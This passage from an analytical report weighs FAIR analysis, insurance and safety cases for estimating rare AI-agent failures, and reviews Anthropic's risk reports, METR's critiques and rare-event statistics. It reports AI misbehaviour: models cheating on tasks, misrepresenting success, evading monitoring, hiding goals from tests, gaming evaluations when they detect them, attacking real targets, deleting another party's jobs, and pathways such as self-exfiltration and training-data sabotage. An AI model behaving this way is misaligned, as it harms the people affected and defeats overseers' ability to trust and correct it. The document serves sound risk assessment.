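Competition is a more relevant problem, because insurers fighting for customers are tempted to drop their safety requirements. Trout and colleagues argue that cyber insurers could have limited the ransomware surge by requiring two-factor authentication earlier. The AI market may be especially vulnerable because, as Leung and colleagues report, most specialist policies come from agencies that underwrite on behalf of insurers. An agency that earns money from each sale but pays few of the claims has less reason to be strict.

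### What a quote tells a deployer

A quote is most informative about losses that are limited in size and clearly covered by the policy. Suppose an insurer inspects the operations agent and offers the $50 million policy for $400,000 a year. If expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, the insurer expects to pay $260,000 a year in claims. About $50,000 of this is for recoverable failures, which leaves $210,000 for severe ones. Dividing that by $50 million gives a rate of 0.0042 severe failures a year, less than half the company's own estimate.

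A cheap policy would be useful outside evidence that the risk is low, but the company should read the exclusions before relying on it. The policy may be cheap because it excludes failures of the underlying model. The insurer may also be underpricing to win customers, or may have misjudged the risk.

Underwriters sometimes judge rare risks well. Early nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this was the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time had put the figure at once in 20,000. But nuclear insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, whereas an underwriter who only reads a questionnaire about an agent may know less about its risks than the customer does.

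A refusal is harder to interpret. Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND told Carrier Management that AI companies are still discovering what their systems can do and what controls they need. An insurer may therefore refuse because it can't estimate the risk, even if the risk is small. Leung and colleagues treat exclusions as a market response, not as proof that a risk is uninsurable. An absolute exclusion applies equally to an assistant that drafts emails and an agent that can delete backups, so it provides almost no evidence about the risk of either. If an insurer inspected both of the operations company's options and agreed to cover only the narrower agent, its decision would be much stronger evidence about their risks.

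Even a generous policy may compensate customers for lost data but can't recover it, and it may not save the company. After a severe failure, customers could claim $350 million. The policy would pay $50 million and the company's assets another $50 million, leaving the company bankrupt and $250 million unpaid. Up to a limit of $300 million, any extra cover for a severe failure would go entirely to customers, so the company has little financial reason to buy it.

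## How does a safety case justify the risk that remains?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of arguments that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models is low. These are the fullest public examples of safety cases for AI.

### The parts of a safety case

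*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and other safety-critical industries have since taken it up. A regulator that relies on safety cases sets a goal and leaves each operator to argue that its own plant or vehicle meets it, instead of prescribing one checklist for everyone. British operators often must also show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

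A safety case starts with a top-level claim about a specific system in a specific setting. Sub-claims break this into parts that someone can check. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The case also lists its assumptions and the challenges that could defeat it.

The operations company could write a safety case for its agent, whose risk is ten times the board's limit of a 0.1% chance a year of losing more than $10 million. Suppose the company has a person approve every deletion and keeps a second copy of all backups where the agent can't reach it.

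| Part of the case | The operations company's version |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In the company's own operations, the current agent has less than a 0.1% chance a year of destroying customers' data beyond recovery |
| Sub-claim about attempts | The agent attempts this no more than once in a million tasks, or 0.1 times a year |
| Sub-claim about safeguards | Approvals and the second copy prevent permanent loss in at least 99% of attempts |
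| Evidence | The developer's tests and the company's logs; staff's attempts to destroy test data through the agent's accounts; practice restorations |
| Assumptions | The model, its permissions and the number of tasks stay the same |
| Challenges | The agent finds a staff password in a customer's files; approvers stop reading the requests; the second copy turns out to be corrupt |

Multiplying 0.1 attempts by a 1% failure rate gives 0.001 permanent losses a year, which is just within the board's limit.

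The company can test its safeguards directly. If 300 varied attempts to destroy data all fail, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. The attempts have to resemble what the agent might try, and they have to vary because running the same command 300 times would show little more than running it once.

The sub-claim about attempts is much harder to support, because the company can't watch the agent long enough to measure something so rare. Support for it depends mostly on what the developer knows about the model. If the agent made an attempt once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of a permanent loss would be about 1% a year, and the case would fail.

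A challenge can also defeat a case without showing that any claim is false. Suppose the approvers read every request carefully during the tests, but later got bored and read less carefully. The 300 results would still be accurate, but they would no longer be evidence about what happens in routine use.

### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first such report and a practice run. It assessed Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. They only estimated the risk, so a reader would still need a threshold to decide whether it was acceptable.

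Anthropic concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Its full report found strong reassurance against sabotage that an AI would have to carry out reliably for a long time without being detected, but less against harm from a single action. The operations company's severe failure would be a single action, so the weaker reassurance is the relevant one.

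Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating, "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It uses "catastrophe" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

The company considers eight pathways to such harm:

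- doing poor work on safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
- planting weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- continuing to run inside the company without authorisation
- sabotaging research at another AI developer
- distorting decisions in a major government.

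For each of the eight pathways, Anthropic asks whether the model would try it, whether it could succeed, and whether anyone would notice. It also makes four general claims to argue that every pathway is less likely.

### METR agreed with the conclusion more than the argument

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a separate report on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning.

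| Anthropic's general claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
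| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

METR was uncertain about hidden goals partly because models may recognise tests. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought it might have missed other, possibly worse, behaviour. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it did not check the two models in the same way.

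The evidence on the model's abilities was also thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first said that this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR also noted that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without criteria for failure set in advance, it is hard to tell how strongly a pass suggests that the model has no such goals.

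METR acknowledged in its review that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence against frequent, visible failures, but much weaker evidence against rare or hidden ones. It can support a decision to keep the model deployed, but it could not have justified the release because it did not exist yet.

A second review, by METR (2026) in May, had a similar result. It examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

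Either conclusion may well be right. But a deployer that wants to rely on a safety case needs the argument to be sound, even if the conclusion is right, because it will have to apply the same argument to a new model before anyone has weeks of experience with it.

### The August 2026 argument

By April 2026, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous in this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

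The August report was more formal. Its 186 pages cover Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The blogger thezvi works through the report's argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic defines a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable, illegal, unethical or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to observe the computation, and it excludes honest mistakes.

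The report then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic already has reason to believe exists, such as cutting corners to finish a task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, so testers should have a good chance of seeing it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances that testing could easily miss. For each kind:

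risk = probability that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |

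Anthropic covers what this table leaves out by arguing that its eight pathways are a sufficient guide to the danger, and that the risk from misalignment someone creates on purpose is low.

Nearly all of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to act against Anthropic's wishes without leaving signs that its overseers could detect. Finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if models lack these skills, but very little evidence if they have them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had these skills.

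Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the claim is true of a certain model.

| | No strong covert capabilities | Strong covert capabilities | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 95% | 5% | |
| Chance that unknown pervasive misalignment exists | 0.1% | 5% | 0.345% |
| Share of harm that safeguards miss | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Chance × share | 0.01% | 4.5% | 0.23% |

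About 96% of the risk comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false. Multiplying the two averages, 0.345% and 14%, would give 0.05%, roughly a fifth of the correct figure. This is too low because the same hidden skills make misalignment harder to find and harder to stop.

This also supports one of thezvi's objections. Anthropic considers its safeguards somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. But if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to notice it, which is a reason to expect the safeguards to fail too. In the invented example, the safeguards miss 14% of the harm on average but 68% if the misalignment exists.

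Anthropic supports the claim mainly with tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing out their steps, keeping their plans out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. The blogger thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so as models improve.

It is easier to doubt that Anthropic would notice a problem, even one the model did nothing to hide. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's reading of the report, highlights an incident in which an agent deleted a large number of jobs from a sensitive computing cluster. The company's automated monitoring did not cover the agent, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the incident. Nothing about it suggests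 a scheming model, but the absence of observed problems is evidence of safety only to the extent that Anthropic would have detected them.

### Why the rating rose

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Three weeks earlier, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, as posing very low alignment risk.

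Anthropic raised the rating even though it wrote in the August report that its formal arguments "likely still support" the lower one. In the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts of the British government's exercise, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, when it published the August report.

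This may have been good judgement. The formal argument didn't treat cyberattacks separately, and a company that learns its models have attacked strangers has reason to distrust an argument that made such behaviour look unlikely. But the argument didn't determine the rating, so a reader who checked every step would still not know how Anthropic reached it.

The claim that the arguments still supported a "very low" rating is also hard to accept. As thezvi points out, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its sources. His own rating would be at least low, and he leans towards medium.

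The August report also revised Anthropic's rating of a different risk, that people would use its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. In February, Anthropic had rated this risk very low but not negligible. It later discovered that its biology filters had blocked nothing from May 2025 until April 2026 for outside contractors who give feedback on its models. There were about 50,000 of these contractors, according to ai.rud.is. The fault also stopped the filters from recording what they would have flagged. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse, but Anthropic raised the rating to low because its February argument had assumed that the filters were working.

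In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 as low too.

OpenAI adopted safety cases the same month. It had begun rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under the new rules, OpenAI prepares evidence-based safety arguments and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The first review makes sense because several of the 2026 incidents happened long before any customer was involved.

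### Can a company argue fairly for its own safety?

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find reasons to think so. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for how they affect developers' thinking, and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for the worst outcome, where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think this is a fair criticism of badly made cases. They say engineers should build the case from evidence gathered throughout development, instead of writing it at the end.

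Anthropic's reports have had some effect on its practice. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the pilot led the company to revise its threat models substantially and supported changes to training. After METR's first review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic revised it enough for METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. An outside reviewer looking for faults protects against bias better than an author's own efforts to be fair.

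Some AI researchers would go further and have someone write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That is a reason for caution, but METR's reviews serve part of the same purpose and have been useful.

The lack of numbers is a more serious problem for a deployer. Anthropic gives a rough size for the harm it fears but no probability, and "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the executive summary rated alignment risk as "low" and the body rated it as "very low". Numbers such as 1% and 0.01% would be harder to confuse than these labels.

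A range would at least give reviewers something to disagree with, as it does in estimates of cyber risk, even though Anthropic could object that a number would be falsely precise because nobody has data on AI-enabled catastrophes. The reports are still informative apart from their ratings. According to ai.rud.is, the ratings are the least interesting part and the incident write-ups are the most useful, because the write-ups make specific claims that could be proved false.

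Anthropic also profits from the conclusion, because it sells the models. It wrote the argument, and METR reviewed it under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR disclosed the veto and reported only one change, which reworded a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. In May, METR published a review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so the arrangement did not prevent public criticism.

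Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is a better arrangement in principle, but the trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out. Anthropic volunteered a good deal of embarrassing information in that report, and thezvi was somewhat reassured about the company's candour but less confident that the risk was low.

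Feakins and colleagues make the deeper objection that AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of its method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the safety argument. AI developers tend to build a model first and then argue that it is safe because testing has found nothing too alarming. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gave no argument for why the evidence supported the claim.

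This is less true of Anthropic's recent work. For Mythos Preview, the company checked its training environments for tasks that could reward cheating or power-seeking, fixed many of the problems it found, and monitored the model during training. But some faulty environments got through, and the company had not measured how well the checks worked. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers understand why an engine's parts hold together under stress, whereas nobody can yet derive a language model's behaviour from its design. Until somebody can, safety cases will have to rely on testing more than a safety engineer would like.

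### What a buyer can take from a developer's case

The operations company needs evidence about how often its agent will attempt something destructive. The ratings in its supplier Anthropic's risk report don't provide this, because they cover harm that would destabilise global systems. Destroying the data of hundreds of customers would ruin the operations company without destabilising global systems, so a model could do this every year and still, in principle, deserve a rating of "very low".

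The setting also differs. The pilot concentrated on use inside Anthropic or a major government, where a misaligned model would have the most power. The April update covered six of the eight pathways, leaving out the two that run through outside organisations because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. It also excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, although a buyer would bear the losses from both. The February report had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, so a buyer can't assume successive reports cover the same risks.

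A developer's safeguards don't necessarily come with the model. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on monitoring its own staff's agents and on its internal security, and a customer has neither unless it builds or buys them. METR found a similar gap in the Opus 4.6 report, which it thought should have stated the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Part of the case would be much less convincing if that assumption were false. Two products built on the same model may also need different safety cases. For example, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical parameters, but Fable 5 has broader filters.

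| Part of the developer's case | What the operations company can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's tendencies | Use them as partial evidence about attempts, if it runs the same version |
| Accounts of incidents | Check whether its own restrictions would have stopped the same behaviour |
| List of pathways to harm | Use it as a prompt for its own, more ordinary list |
| The developer's internal monitoring and security | Give them no weight unless they also cover customers |
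| Overall rating | Give it almost no weight, because it covers a different harm |

Anthropic's tests are useful to a small company, which could never investigate for itself whether a model pursues hidden goals. Anthropic found no sign of this in its models, which makes persistent, planned sabotage of the operations company less likely. But it also found that Mythos Preview would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task. That finding is more relevant to a company whose agent restores backups under pressure, and it gives no reason to expect fewer than one destructive attempt in a million tasks.

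The company would therefore do better to base its case mainly on its own safeguards. If they prevented permanent loss in 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%, the agent could make one attempt a year, ten times the company's estimate, and still be within the board's limit. Supporting the 99.9% figure would take about 3,000 successful tests instead of 300, but the company could run them itself without knowing how the developer trained the model.

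The company should record the model version and date for anything it takes from its supplier, because a developer's case can become outdated quickly. METR thought that even the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 might be too large to support strong conclusions about the newer model from the older one's behaviour. A buyer that cited the July 2026 rating of Fable 5 would have had to reopen its case within three weeks. The new label would not have required changing any number in the buyer's calculation, but the incidents behind it were a good reason to test the buyer's restrictions again.

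## How do the three methods compare when failures are rare?

The operations company estimates that its agent causes a severe failure once in 10 million tasks, and all three methods depend on that estimate. An analyst using FAIR multiplies it by a cost, an underwriter uses it to set a premium, and the writer of a safety case has to defend it. The company can check the estimate against the agent's record, but a clean record proves little about failures this rare.

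### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent does n independent tasks, each with the same small chance p of a severe failure. The chance that all n tasks go well is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives such a record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n independent tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Since 3/300 is 1%, 300 failed attempts to destroy test data were enough to support a claim about 1% of attempts.

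| What the company wants to show | Failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Time at 100,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable failures are below the break-even rate | 1 in 2,400 | 7,200 | 26 days |
| Severe failures are below the break-even rate | 5.4 in 10 million | 5.6 million | 56 years |
| Severe failures are no more common than estimated | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 years |

A year without a severe failure shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 tasks, or three a year. This upper bound is 300 times the company's estimate.

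Even 300 years might not be enough. If the agent's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10 million, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 30 million tasks without a failure. After a single failure, the company would need about 47 million tasks in total to support the same claim. An agent ten times safer than the standard would have a 74% chance of passing the first time.

An analyst with no other evidence should also be cautious about predicting the future from a clean record. If the analyst starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean tasks, the chance that the next n will also be clean is only about one half.

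Counting failures works much better when they are common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of two behaviours, misrepresenting success and evading monitoring, in about 2% of sessions each. Roughly 170 sessions per behaviour is enough to estimate each rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, if the sessions were independent. If Zhang had found no cases, he could have concluded only that the rate was below about 1 in 2,900, using the rule of three.

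### What engineers learned from critical software

Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

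Testers usually fix each fault they find, so one could try to predict the software's future reliability from how quickly it improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug fixing. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

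They also reject the popular shortcut of combining several less reliable parts and assuming that they fail independently. They argue that nobody can confirm that assumption by experiment at such low failure rates, even for programs written by separate teams.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that we can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. In a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, he adds that even if a system achieved extremely high reliability, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

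There are exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing cuts the expected wait for a failure from 1.1 million years to 16 days.

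The operations agent is closer to this exception than a flight computer is. It does a task about every five minutes, and the company could run thousands of simulated tasks at once. At 50 cents each, 30 million simulated tasks would cost $15 million, or five years of the agent's yield. This is far too much for the operations company, but a large developer could afford it. Someone would also have to check the results, and Butler and Finelli note that checking often takes much longer than running the test.

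### Why the bound is weaker for agents

The rule of three assumes that the tested tasks are like the real ones. If an agent has installed 30 million updates safely, that is very little evidence about how it restores backups. The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the agent makes its mistakes in batches of ten, as in the earlier example, 30 million tasks amount to 3 million trials, and the upper bound is ten times higher.

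The company also has to start counting failure-free tasks again whenever the model changes. If the supplier replaces the model every six months and the company completes 50,000 tasks with each version, the company's own clean record can never show a severe-failure rate below about 1 in 17,000. Experience with the old version is still useful evidence if the new one behaves similarly, but the company can't assume that it will. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies with scale among the limitations of its argument.

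A record may also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If the company detects only 73% of them, as in the earlier example with three imperfect steps, it needs about 41 million apparently clean tasks instead of 30 million. Anthropic's first search missed an incident because the AI agent doing the search overlooked a whole set of transcripts in which models had internet access (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Detection may be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

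The problem most specific to AI is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. But if an agent always behaved well when it suspected a test, and it suspected one in 96% of simulated tasks, only 1.2 million of the 30 million tasks would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound would then rise from 1 to 25 severe failures in 10 million tasks, well above the break-even rate of 5.4. This is a worst case, and a routine software update probably looks less like a test than an alignment evaluation does.

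Researchers know much less about how often evaluation awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this by examining models' internal activity. Anthropic found evidence linking Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or of whether it made the model look better or worse.

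A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

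Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A deployer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard safety margin, because the error can go either way.

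Even so, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines Mythos 5's attack on real people during AISI's exercise. It recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thinks the situation is simulated. In the paper's replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking this, and it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

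### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

If counting failures would take centuries, the company needs a way to learn more from each test. Researchers have tried two statistical approaches, but the estimates from both can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from near misses. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a test and still have a 1% chance of complying if someone asks again. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, p, for each request and convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the risk of the worst request in a much larger set.

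"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the highest risk among 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The paper also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, depending on the instructions a company gave it. Predictions of the highest probability of such a choice were wrong by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. This second test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

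The operations company could in principle use 300,000 simulated tasks to make a forecast about 30 million real ones. At 50 cents each, the simulated tasks would cost $150,000, before counting repeated runs of each task. A forecast of 1 severe failure in 10 million tasks would not settle the decision, because if the true rate were ten times higher, the company would expect 0.1 severe failures a year, almost twice the break-even rate. A forecast of 1 in 100 million would leave enough room for a tenfold error. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real tasks differ from test tasks, so the forecast would not solve that problem either.

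Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it fails often. They then correct for the change by multiplying each failure's count by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if the altered model fails in one run in ten and each failure is a million times less likely under the original model, the original failure rate is 1 in 10 million.

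For a set of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to alter the model. A gain of that size would cut the cost of 30 million simulated tasks from $15 million to less than $20,000. But the events were particular pieces of text appearing in the output, and the two models studied were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, about 5% of estimates were wrong by a factor of roughly 16 or more.

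The altered model may also produce one kind of failure and miss others, in which case the estimate will usually be too low. Each estimate covers only one fixed input, whereas the operations agent faces thousands of different situations. The company can't use the method if it rents access to a model, because the method requires the weights. A developer or a company with an open-weight model could run the calculation.

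When there are no useful data, analysts can ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose doing this in six steps:

1. choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk
2. break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do
3. estimate these values for a world without AI
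4. choose evidence about AI, such as scores on a benchmark
5. ask experts how the values would change at different scores
6. combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of them, discussed their disagreements and then gave new estimates. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities of success. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Language models playing the role of experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but often gave lower quantities and were more confident.

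Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. Their study is also about people who misuse AI, not agents that misbehave on their own, although they intend the method to cover loss of control too. The pattern of disagreement is a bad sign for the operations company because its greatest uncertainty is a quantity, the number of times a year its agent will try to destroy data.

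How an analyst combines expert opinions can also change which option ranks first. Suppose three experts put the rate of severe failures at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 a year. With the middle estimate, the operations agent has a net value of $2.2 million a year, the best of the four options. With the average, 0.037, its net value falls to about $850,000, less than that of human staff. Murray and colleagues' simulation draws on every expert's estimates, so its result would be close to the one from the average. Averaging is the better choice for a rare disaster, because taking the middle estimate ignores the possibility that the highest one is right.

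### The three methods side by side

Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI, so a deployer can't look up which method to trust. The comparison below uses the operations agent.

| | FAIR | Underwriting | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What could failures cost the company in a year? | At what price, if any, will an insurer pay for them? | Is the agent safe enough for this use? |
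| Evidence it needs | Ranges for the frequency and cost of failures | Claims, inspections and loss scenarios from many customers | Tests and logs, with an argument that connects them to the claim |
| Treatment of the unknown | Wider ranges | Higher premiums, limits and exclusions | Stated assumptions and challenges |
| Who checks it | Usually the company's own analysts | An insurer with money at stake | Reviewers inside or outside the company |
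| Typical error | Precise results from a guessed rate | Treating failures with a shared cause as independent | A persuasive argument with an untested assumption |
| Verdict on recoverable failures | $300,000 a year, within the board's limits | Insurable above a $50,000 deductible | The company's logs can support a claim within months |
| Verdict on severe failures | A 1% chance a year of losing $50 million, ten times the board's limit | Insurable up to $50 million, unless the policy excludes failures of the model | Just within the board's limit, given extra safeguards and no more than 0.1 attempts a year |

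The methods agree about recoverable failures, which are common enough to count. They reach different verdicts on severe failures because they assess different things. The FAIR analysis covers the agent as it is now. The insurer considers only its own share of the loss, which can't exceed $50 million a year. The safety case covers an improved version of the agent, in which a person must approve every deletion and customers have a second copy of their backups. A company could therefore reject the current agent on the FAIR analysis, insure it and write a convincing safety case for the improved version without contradicting itself.

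A more serious problem is that all three verdicts depend on the supplier's estimate of 0.1 destructive attempts a year. If the true figure were one a year, the current agent's expected loss from severe failures would be about $5 million a year. An insurer that knew this would charge about $7.8 million for the policy instead of $850,000, and the safety case for the improved agent would fail too. Because they share this estimate, the three favourable verdicts are much weaker evidence than they seem.

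The methods differ in how easily someone can spot this problem. In a safety case, the estimate appears as a claim with its own evidence, so a reviewer can challenge it directly. In a FAIR analysis, the estimate is one of several inputs to a simulation, and a board that sees only the final curve may never ask about it. An insurer may reveal its doubts only through a high premium or an exclusion.

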